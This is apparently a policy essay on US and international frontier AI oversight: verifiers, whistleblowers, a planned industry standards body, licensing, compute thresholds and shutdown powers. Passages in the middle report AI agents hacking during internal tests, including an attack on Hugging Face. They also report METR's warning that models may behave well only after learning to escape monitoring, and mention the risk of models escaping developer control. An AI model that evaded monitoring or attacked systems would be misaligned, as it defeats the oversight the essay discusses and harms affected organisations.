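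Developers would still choose and pay their verifiers, as the factories in Gujarat did under the old system. The bill tries to compensate by making verifiers prove their independence from the AI industry and taking away their licence if a model they approved turns out to be inadequately safe. Catastrophes are rare, though, so a careless verifier could keep its licence for years. The bill also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. The Under Secretary could order extra assessments to check a verifier's findings, which is the closest the bill comes to Gujarat's repeat measurements. Ordering them for a random sample every year would make them a much stronger deterrent.

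Fathom, an organisation that promotes this model, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than Congress can rewrite a law. That is plausible, but developers are the verifiers' customers, so competition could reward leniency as well as skill. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, in a statement on Capitol Releases, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but wanted clearer auditing provisions.

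In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). By November, Trahan was rewriting the bill. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would add disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the July version would have blocked new state duties on audits, but the rewrite would let stricter state duties on audits and incident reporting stand. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

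### Too few people and too much to read

Even strong legal access rights require people who can use them. The Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says of METR's team at Anthropic, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." His firm sells security services, so it has an interest in more checking, but the team's small size supports his point.

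Anthropic's three hacking incidents involved 6 of 141,006 test runs. An assessor who read 1,000 randomly chosen runs would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six, and would have had to read about 15,400 for an even chance. Assessors therefore use AI to search the records. Mother Jones reports that Greenblatt found the AI agents' analyses in the Hugging Face inquiry were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. It would help readers judge how thorough an assessment was if the report included how many records people read and how many only AI reviewed.

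Developers can also withdraw access, since most of it is voluntary. They might do so openly, or they might grant access later, narrow its scope or answer questions slowly. Outsiders can look for such changes by comparing each agreement with the last, and an assessor can insist on the right to announce when and why its access ended. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer that refused its verifier proper access could be fined up to $1 million a day, and the verifier would have to describe in its report any significant limits on its access.

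### Whistleblowers

Employees may know of a problem that no assessor has thought to ask about. California's SB 53 protects staff whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they must reasonably believe that the developer is breaking the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report their concern to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to act on the problem. Large developers must also offer an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

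An engineer who found a danger outside their own job might not qualify. However, California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected crime or breach of regulations to the government. New York's general labour law also covers former employees and contractors, and protects reports of serious public dangers even if no law has been broken. Utah's HB 286 would have given AI whistleblowers a right to sue, but it died in the state senate after the White House opposed it, according to Broadband Breakfast.

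No federal law deals specifically with AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a security vulnerability, a violation of federal law or a failure to respond to a substantial danger. A whistleblower who lost their job could get it back with double the lost pay, and companies could not make staff sign these rights away. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reported that the June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act also included whistleblower protections, but the July bill has no section on them.

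Contracts have kept staff quiet. In 2024 former OpenAI employees revealed that the company had threatened to cancel departing staff's shares, often worth more than the rest of their savings, unless they promised never to criticise it. OpenAI then dropped the requirement. That June, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking companies for anonymous reporting channels and a promise not to retaliate.

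In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni later wrote that in his last week at the company, a month after Altman's promise, he saw evaluators bargaining for small improvements in access. Outsiders cannot check his account, but it is consistent with the terms OpenAI announced in November.

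Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill lists outside evaluators among the people whom staff may safely report concerns to. Lawmakers could add evaluators approved by a public authority. Companies would object that evaluators might take their secrets to a rival, a worry that Reuters has reported, so the rule would need strict confidentiality duties. Without this change, employees who know what went wrong may be afraid to tell an evaluator embedded in their own company.

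## Setting up an industry standards body

An auditor needs rules to audit against, and so far developers have mostly written their own. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* criticised their safety plans for sometimes lacking numerical limits, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, claims that each of the three leading developers has weakened or sidestepped its own commitments in the past two years. A standards body would hold competing developers to one set of rules that no single company could rewrite.

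Companies can want shared safety rules and still have a reason to break them. Suppose an accident at any of five developers would cost each of them $600 million in lost sales. A precaution costs a developer $10 million and lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point, which reduces each developer's expected losses by $6 million. A developer that takes the precaution alone therefore loses $4 million. If all five take it, each spends $10 million and avoids $30 million in expected losses, but any one of them could still save $4 million by cheating. If inspectors have a 20% chance of catching a cheat, the penalty must exceed $20 million to make cheating unprofitable on average.

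### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in his essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokers. Firms that sell securities to the public generally must join FINRA, which writes rules, examines its members, and can fine them or ban them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals. Thomas (2026) notes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that he had suggested a similar body for AI in April, and that Google had adopted the structure in June.

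Under Hassabis's plan, developers would at first volunteer their most advanced models for testing up to 30 days before release. The body would look for dangerous hacking and biological abilities and for signs of deception. Once its tests proved reliable, developers could offer a model in the United States only if it passed them. The body would also develop secret tests so that developers couldn't train their models to pass. It could coordinate a slowdown if necessary. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he wanted the body running before the end of the year.

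He expected the federal government to oversee the body, but the White House never issued the executive order it had drafted. Stan's (2026) *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* reports that the draft lacked support inside the administration. A Chinese summary of the same reporting, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the outcome to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. It adds that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

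OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

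According to 李, SAFA would mainly support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, specify how developers should carry out their existing safety promises, and certify auditors. The Frontier Model Forum already has a mandate to identify best practices, but certifying auditors would give SAFA some influence over who checks its members.

The planners had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. Some thought CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had too few resources to do all the work, but they had not agreed how to divide it. They had also not decided who could join. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models it evaluates, and the planners did not expect the first round to include Meta or many open-weight developers.

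The working group was considering METR founder Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano as scientific advisers, though it had not approached everyone on its list. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISSI. He would bring expertise, but SAFA would need rules on whether someone with those ties could take part in decisions about OpenAI.

As of early December, SAFA still appears to be a plan. None of the three companies is known to have announced a launch, and a news aggregator's claim that SAFA has formally started needs confirmation from a founder or from SAFA itself. The companies' target runs into 2027, so their silence doesn't mean they have abandoned the plan.

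### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump signed a one-page accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes four commitments. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and an internal team should check that these controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. A board committee of independent directors should oversee the auditors' reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

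The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that the FTC could still punish companies that break public promises. That is more plausible for a company that falsely claims to have passed an audit than for one that neglects the accord, since the accord only lists what companies "should" do.

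AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary, says that every signatory already had all four layers of control. The companies' December promise to hire external auditors suggests that at least some of them did not. The accord therefore seems to go slightly beyond existing practice, but each company chooses its own auditor, and the text doesn't specify what the auditor must test. SAFA could supply the missing standards. Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord but are not among SAFA's reported founders, so they would have to decide whether to accept those standards.

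### What nuclear operators and chemical companies achieved

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, and all of them joined. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experts on loan from other operators. The team spends around two weeks observing and interviewing staff, then grades the plant from 1 to 5.

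INPO keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the heads of the other operators. The industry's insurer also considers them when setting premiums. A badly run plant therefore costs more to insure and embarrasses its owner's chief executive in front of the peers whose opinion probably matters most.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's standards body, sometimes needed the regulator's power to make a company fix problems that INPO had already identified. *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's 1994 book about INPO, describes how it criticised the managers of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, for years without getting them to make adequate changes. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's recovery plan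 was inadequate, and the chairman and president soon left.

American reactors became more reliable after 1979, with automatic emergency shutdowns falling from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. Nobody can say how much of this INPO caused, because every operator was a member, leaving none for comparison, and regulation, equipment and training improved over the same period. INPO's reviews also missed problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant found that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure.

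The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, began in Canada in 1985, after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American trade association adopted it in 1988 and required members to follow codes on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. But in the 1990s, members mostly assessed themselves.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results of Responsible Care in a study published in 2000. They compared the toxic emissions that members' and non-members' American chemical plants had reported to the government from 1987 to 1996, adjusting for each plant's size and type of business. They found no evidence that Responsible Care made members improve faster, and some evidence that members improved more slowly. Companies with relatively high emissions were also more likely to join. King and Lenox concluded that it is hard for an industry to regulate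 itself without explicit penalties.

In two later studies covering 1988 to 2001, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme, but cut accidents by about two-thirds. This is possibly because an explosion destroys the company's own factory, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, an AI standards body without penalties might be quite good at stopping agents from damaging their developer's own systems, but bad at stopping models from helping strangers commit crimes.

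The evidence about Responsible Care is stronger because researchers could compare members with non-members. The differences between the programmes suggest why INPO probably did better. INPO sent inspectors, and poor grades had consequences. Nuclear operators also knew that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them. Most were regional monopolies in the 1980s and could pass the cost of safety on to their customers, while chemical companies competed with each other and with firms outside the programme.

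Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few developers, and a disaster at one could damage them all. But AI developers compete at least as hard as chemical companies do, and some of their strongest rivals are outside SAFA's planning group.

| Body | Who takes part | Who checks | Consequence of failing | Government's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Brokers dealing with the public, by law | FINRA's examiners | Fines, suspension or a ban | SEC approves rules and hears appeals |
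| INPO | All US nuclear operators | INPO's teams, with experts from other plants | Poor grade seen by other operators; higher insurance costs | Separate regulator can shut a plant |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Members of the chemical trade association | Mostly the companies themselves | No explicit penalty | Separate pollution and safety laws |
| White House accord | Six companies | An auditor each company chooses | None in the text | President signed; no agency supervises |
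| SAFA, as reported in September | Undecided | Certified auditors, perhaps SAFA itself | Undecided | None planned |

### Choosing the rules

A standards body must first decide whose models to cover. Thomas would start with any developer whose model took at least 10^26 operations to train, and later replace that limit with a test of capability. He would have a government supervisor set the limit, because existing members would be tempted to set it to their own advantage, while SAFA would set its own limit. Thomas would make foreign developers follow the rules without giving them a vote. No private body can impose those rules on DeepSeek or Alibaba, but a law could stop American cloud companies from hosting uncertified models.

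A board dominated by the largest developers could write rules that suit them. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, and Thomas recommends a similar independent majority for AI, with members electing the industry governors. He also expects a standards body to write only the minimum set of rules unless a supervisor can set a deadline for a new rule and write it if the body's response is inadequate. SAFA would have no such supervisor.

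Industry funding can also undermine a standards body's independence. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare industry-funded evaluation to the credit ratings that banks paid for before the 2008 financial crisis. They would let developers fund shared testing tools, but the work of defining "safe" would be funded entirely from outside the industry. Thomas would instead put a levy on companies that sell computing power, so that no single developer could threaten to withdraw its contribution.

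Inspectors have to see models before the public does. Thirty days would give them more time than outside testers have usually had, but a review timed to release would miss internal deployment. FINRA's oversight had a similar gap. FINRA and its predecessor regularly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage but did not uncover his fraud, which he ran through an investment advisory business that FINRA said was outside its powers. Thomas would avoid this gap by also reviewing models that developers use only in-house.

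Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes annual audits that would first check whether developers follow their own safety plans and later whether they meet common standards. Companies could respond to the findings before the auditor finalised the report, which would then go to the standards body in confidence. This process protects companies' secrets and encourages them to fix problems, but it also gives them time to negotiate the report's wording. The FRONTIER Act would avoid this by having reports go to the government and the developer at the same time.

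If SAFA did its own testing, it could compare developers directly and wouldn't depend on auditors they had chosen. But it would also hold sensitive information about all of them. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this would make it an obvious target for spies. As a compromise, SAFA could assign certified auditors to developers and repeat a sample of the auditors' tests, as the experiment in Gujarat did. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that such a body certify a company's processes and continuing monitoring rather than a single test result, since models change quickly and the science of testing them is immature.

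Penalties are the hardest part to arrange without a government. A developer that SAFA expels could keep selling its models, whereas a broker that FINRA expels can no longer sell securities to the public. SAFA could publish violations or demand extra tests, but its strongest penalties would depend on others. Insurers could charge non-members more, large customers could require certification, and, as Thomas suggests, the federal government could buy only from developers that follow approved standards. Members that jointly refused to deal with outsiders would risk breaking competition law.

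A government can also contribute expertise. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute offers to help developers establish good practice that could later inform formal standards, but says it does not want to impose requirements. Its help could improve the rules but would not make anyone obey them. For SAFA to have something like INPO's leverage, a public authority would need to receive SAFA's findings and be able to act on them.

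### Objections and the founders' replies

Critics worry that incumbents will write rules that keep others out. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues that Google's proposal would also let it shape what counts as an AI problem. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, August 2026) reports a related complaint about rules the White House was discussing with large companies. Hassabis replies that start-ups and universities with less advanced models would be exempt, and that any organisation whose model met the benchmarks could become a "Frontier Lab". Thomas adds that taking part would cost little compared with training a frontier model. These replies answer the concern well for a well-funded newcomer, provided that the body's founders don't also control the benchmarks.

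Rules that required developers to monitor every user or withdraw a faulty model would effectively ban open-weight development. Hassabis would apply the same tests to open and closed models and give open-source representatives seats on the board. 李 reports fears that SAFA could shut open-weight developers out of writing the standards. These developers may be happy to avoid the first evaluations, but the rules could apply to them later, once their models are capable enough.

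An industry body could also give politicians an excuse to wait. Chris Lehane of OpenAI answers this in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*, saying that industry standards would "complement — not replace" mandatory federal safeguards and presenting them as something companies can do immediately. In June, OpenAI said in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the world needs more than voluntary commitments. Lehane's reply is reasonable while the bills in Congress are stalled. Even Illinois's audit requirement does not start until 2028, according to Tam's *United States*. But if the White House is waiting for the companies to agree, any one of them can delay regulation by holding out. The founders could make their reply more convincing by publishing a date on which SAFA would hand its rules to a public authority, and by supporting a specific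 bill.

Outsiders could judge SAFA within its first year or two. It would be a bad sign if every rule matched what the founders already did, if no founder ever failed an audit, or if SAFA learned of its members' incidents from news reports. If a founder postponed a release because of a failed test, that would be better evidence that the rules bind, especially if a rival was about to launch.

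## Licensing developers and models

A licensing rule forbids an activity until an authority permits it, and the authority can refuse permission or later withdraw it. A disclosure rule only requires a developer to tell others about something it is free to do. New York's RAISE Act is a disclosure rule, although large developers must register with the state by 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The state can take action against a company that fails to register, and officials will review companies' safety plans, but a registered company doesn't need their approval to train or release a model.

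The difference between licensing and disclosure rules matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose testers can't tell whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. A disclosure rule lets the developer publish that uncertainty and release the model anyway, while a licensing rule makes the developer wait until it can satisfy the authority. Some laws let an authority halt a model only after showing that it is dangerous, so the uncertain model would still go on sale. Most current American proposals work this way, even when critics call them licensing.

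Requiring a licence addresses two of the problems with separate development. It stops the most optimistic developer from taking a risky step alone, and it lets a cautious developer wait without losing to a rival, as long as the rival needs the same permission.

### What to license

A licence for the whole company resembles an airline's operating certificate. The authority examines the company's management, security and incident record. The licence's conditions can cover everything the company does, including internal deployment, but a well-run company can still build a dangerous model.

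One advantage of licensing data centres is that the largest ones are few and hard to hide. Licensing them would also reach developers who rent computing power. But the owner of a data centre may not know what its customers are training, and the same chips run many harmless programs.

Requiring a licence for each large training run lets the authority act before a dangerous model exists. But nobody can test the model yet, so officials have to rely on the developer's plans and predictions.

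Requiring a licence to release a model gives officials the most evidence, but it comes late. It would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents were running in an internal test. Drug approval had a similar gap. In the early 1960s the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not approve the sedative thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects. But the drug's American distributor gave samples to more than 1,000 doctors, supposedly for research, and some American children were born with injuries as a result.

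A legislature can combine these options. It could require companies to hold a license to train very large models, with conditions on how they use those models internally, and to get separate permission before releasing a model that scores alarmingly high on tests of dangerous abilities.

### Drawing the line with computing power

Lawmakers usually want to exempt small developers, most commonly by setting a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Engineers estimate this amount as 6 × parameters × tokens. Parameters are the learned numbers in a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to produce the model's prediction and four to learn from the result. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the formula counts only the parameters used.

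| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 400 billion | 40 trillion | 9.6 × 10^25 | No |
| Larger model | 500 billion | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Larger model with less data | 500 billion | 33 trillion | 9.9 × 10^25 | No |
| Smaller model after more training | 400 billion | 42 trillion | 1.01 × 10^26 | Yes, if the law counts later training |
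| Small model trained on the larger one's answers | 50 billion | 20 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | No |

The first two models might be equally dangerous, but only the larger one would need a licence. Its developer could avoid the rule by using 17.5% less data, which might barely affect what the model can do.

Later training can push the smaller model past the threshold in California's SB 53, which counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. Another 2 trillion tokens would be enough. Responsibility is harder to assign if a different company does the later training. Under the European Commission's guidance, that company generally takes on a model provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original computation. For the smaller model, a third would be 3.2 × 10^25 operations.

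Distillation can pass on much of a stronger model's ability with a fraction of the computation. The small model in the last row falls below even the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. The EU also counts the computation a developer uses to generate training data, but the model would still be under the threshold. Writing a trillion tokens with the larger model would take about 10^24 operations, for a total of 7 × 10^24.

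A fixed threshold for training computation also becomes outdated as training methods improve. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that continued, the performance of a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched in two years with about 1.25 × 10^25. Developers can also improve a model's answers by running it longer on each question, which doesn't count as training.

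The AI Kill Switch Act would cover a system only if training it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices and its operator had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys a larger training run, so developers could use more computing without being covered. More efficient training is a reason to lower that limit, because it lets developers train equally capable systems with less computing.

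President Trump's June executive order on AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the National Security Agency use a classified test of models' hacking ability to decide which ones are "covered". This test tracks the danger more closely than a count of operations does. But developers can't work out in advance whether a model will be covered, although they can ask, and the test could miss a model that is dangerous only in biology.

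A compute threshold is better for choosing which models officials should examine than for judging which are dangerous. A law could require developers to notify the authority of any training run above a fairly low threshold, and the authority could then use test results to decide which models need a licence. Officials would have to regularly review both the compute threshold and the test results that trigger a licence. A cluster of models just below the compute threshold would suggest that developers were designing models to avoid it.

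### Evidence, deadlines and appeals

A company that wants to sell a new medicine has to submit results from controlled trials. AI has no agreed equivalent, so an authority would probably ask for several kinds of evidence, such as the developer's test results, an outside evaluator's report, proof that the model's weights are hard to steal, and a full account of earlier incidents. Test results alone would not be enough, since a model may behave well only because it has learned to escape monitoring, as METR warned. Officials would also need to see how the developer trained it.

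The law has to specify who decides on licences. A minister can act quickly but may favour political allies. An independent agency is better protected from political pressure, but it needs its own experts and can become too close to the companies it regulates.

A licensing law also has to specify what happens if the authority misses its deadline. When thalidomide's American distributor applied to sell the drug in 1960, the FDA had 60 days to object, after which the company could start selling it. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60 days each time. The drug's link to birth defects became clear in late 1961. A less stubborn reviewer might have let the deadline pass, so an AI law should not count a missed deadline as approval for the most dangerous models.

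The authority might attach conditions to a licence, such as allowing only certain customers to use the model, requiring the developer to monitor for misuse, or setting a date for another review. It also needs the power to suspend a licence when new evidence appears, and the willingness to use that power. In November 2001, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant for an inspection, but the commission let it run until February 2002. The following month, workers discovered a hole in the plant's reactor lid. The commission's inspector general concluded that the commission had delayed the shutdown largely to spare the owner expense.

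Developers should be able to appeal to a court, and the authority should have to give its reasons. The law can keep a model offline during an urgent appeal, but then the court has to decide within days or weeks. Otherwise a mistaken suspension could last longer than the model's useful life.

### How the idea fared after 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. Congress never created the agency, and two years later Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

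Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the 2023 hearing. That September they published a framework for a law under which an independent body would license companies developing advanced general-purpose models or AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Congress did not pass it. In 2025 they introduced a narrower bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, that would bar companies from deploying the most advanced systems unless they took part in a testing programme run by the Department of Energy.

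*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, made the fullest early case for licensing. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that models spread quickly. They called for safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and a way to enforce the standards, possibly by requiring a licence to develop or deploy frontier models. They also warned that licensing could protect established companies from competition.

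California, New York and the European Union have since adopted versions of the paper's less demanding ideas, including published safety plans and incident reports. None of the three requires a licence to train or release a frontier model.

### Powers in force and powers proposed

The table runs roughly from the most power over a model's release to the least.

| Measure | What the state may do | Check on its decision | Status in early December 2026 |
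|---|---|---|---|
| China's filing rules | Keep a public AI service off the market until officials accept its filing | Officials rarely explain decisions in public | In force since August 2023 |
| US export controls | Require a licence before foreigners can use a named model | No review by other agencies needed | Used in June 2026, then withdrawn |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Block the release of certain unsafe models | Challenge in federal court | No published text; talks stalled in September |
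| EU AI Act | Order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | EU courts | Enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Order a slowdown or shutdown after a covered incident | Must first consult other officials | In committee |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Ask a judge to halt a model | The judge decides | Private draft |
| Australia's planned regulator | Enforce safety duties with penalties; power to block a model undecided | Undecided | Bill planned for 2027 |
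| Bill for early federal access | Examine a model 45 days before release | Access alone does not let officials refuse | Proposed |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Examine a model for up to 30 days with the developer's agreement | The developer can decline | Signed in June 2026 |

### Approval before release

China comes closest to requiring a general licence. A company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must assess the service's security and file details with the internet regulator. This is formally a filing, but in practice companies wait for the regulator's acceptance before they launch. A total of 302 services had completed the national process by the end of 2024.

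The Chinese tests cover political content, discrimination and other harms, so passing them doesn't show that a model is safe from catastrophic misuse. The rules give China great power over release but little over internal deployment, because they exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public.

The United States has no licensing law for AI, but in June it briefly imposed something close to one. On 12 June, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to obtain an export licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, even inside the United States. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* traces the order to a 2018 law that allows controls on emerging technologies. Anthropic responded by disabling both models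 worldwide. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company called the order disproportionate.

The government was concerned about a way around Fable's safeguards. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that CNN identified Amazon as the company that had found it. Anthropic disputed how serious it was. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) recounts that Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos on 26 June. Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models, saying his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. Neither the government nor Anthropic explained what had changed technically.

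The order took effect at once and ended after 18 days, but it lacked most of what a good licensing system needs. The government had published no test for Anthropic to pass and no deadline for its own decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control office, told Congress that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary, according to S&P Global (2026). The administration was also in court with Anthropic over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply chain risk (News Anyway, *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks*, 2026), so outsiders could not easily rule out retaliation.

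The order may have influenced OpenAI, which released GPT-5.6 only to selected partners on 26 June, at the government's request. OpenAI said such oversight "should not become the long-term default." The administration allowed a broad launch by 8 July.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law. The centre is a liberal think tank that often criticises Trump, but it accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate. Its description fits the two June cases well, since neither company could safely ignore the government's wishes. Ten days before the order against Anthropic, the president signed an executive order stating that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised mandatory licensing.

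The centre wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions but require disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president. It warns that a president could use secret rules to give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or to approve a friend's product while delaying a rival's. Unexplained differences in how long companies wait for approval would be one sign of such abuse.

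Republican Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar have discussed a formal power to block releases. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that developers would have a "duty of care" to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions. The senators disagreed over who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts, while Cruz has said he would like a role for "independent judges".

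### Orders to stop a model

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. A developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before release, but must notify it within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the 10^25 threshold. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents. If they aren't sufficient, it can test the model, with access to the source code if necessary. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the EU market.

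The Commission can fine developers that refuse, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. These powers are only four months old, so there is little experience to judge them by. Because they apply to the EU market, they may never cover a model that a company uses only in its American offices.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. Requiring this in advance makes sense because a shutdown order is useless if nobody can carry it out. After a covered incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown once it had consulted the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. The FRONTIER Act would allow emergency orders before anything went wrong.

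Anthropic's draft bill would give officials less power. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. It could ask only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend the model.

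This would protect developers from another order like June's, which may be part of its appeal to Anthropic. Review by a judge would make favouritism harder and give the company a chance to answer the evidence. But judges have little experience of AI, and officials might struggle to show that a risk was near-term before the harm had begun. The draft would be stronger if the Commerce Department could suspend a model for a few days while it prepared its case.

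### Duties and early access

Australia's planned regulator, with help from the Australian AI Safety Institute, would enforce duties on "frontier AI" companies that want to operate in the country. According to Piper Alderman, companies would have to secure their systems throughout development, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, publish their safety plans and report incidents. The government promises "significant penalties" but has not said how large they would be or whether directors could face them.

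Australia could turn this into a licence by requiring companies to show compliance before they enter the market. The announcement of 10 November doesn't include that requirement. A country with few frontier developers of its own has most to gain from applying the rules to foreign companies that sell there.

A bill to give federal testers access to models 45 days before release would let officials find problems while a developer can still fix them. But the developer could ignore their findings unless another law let officials stop the release.

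Executive Order 14409 already provides for voluntary access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a summary by the lobbying firm BGR, says that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry pushed for 14.

### Prospects after the November elections

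None of the American bills is law. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported in late September that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the election. When the Democrats take control of both chambers in January, Thune will no longer lead the Senate's majority and Cruz will lose his committee chair. Cruz says he still hopes the parties can agree on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

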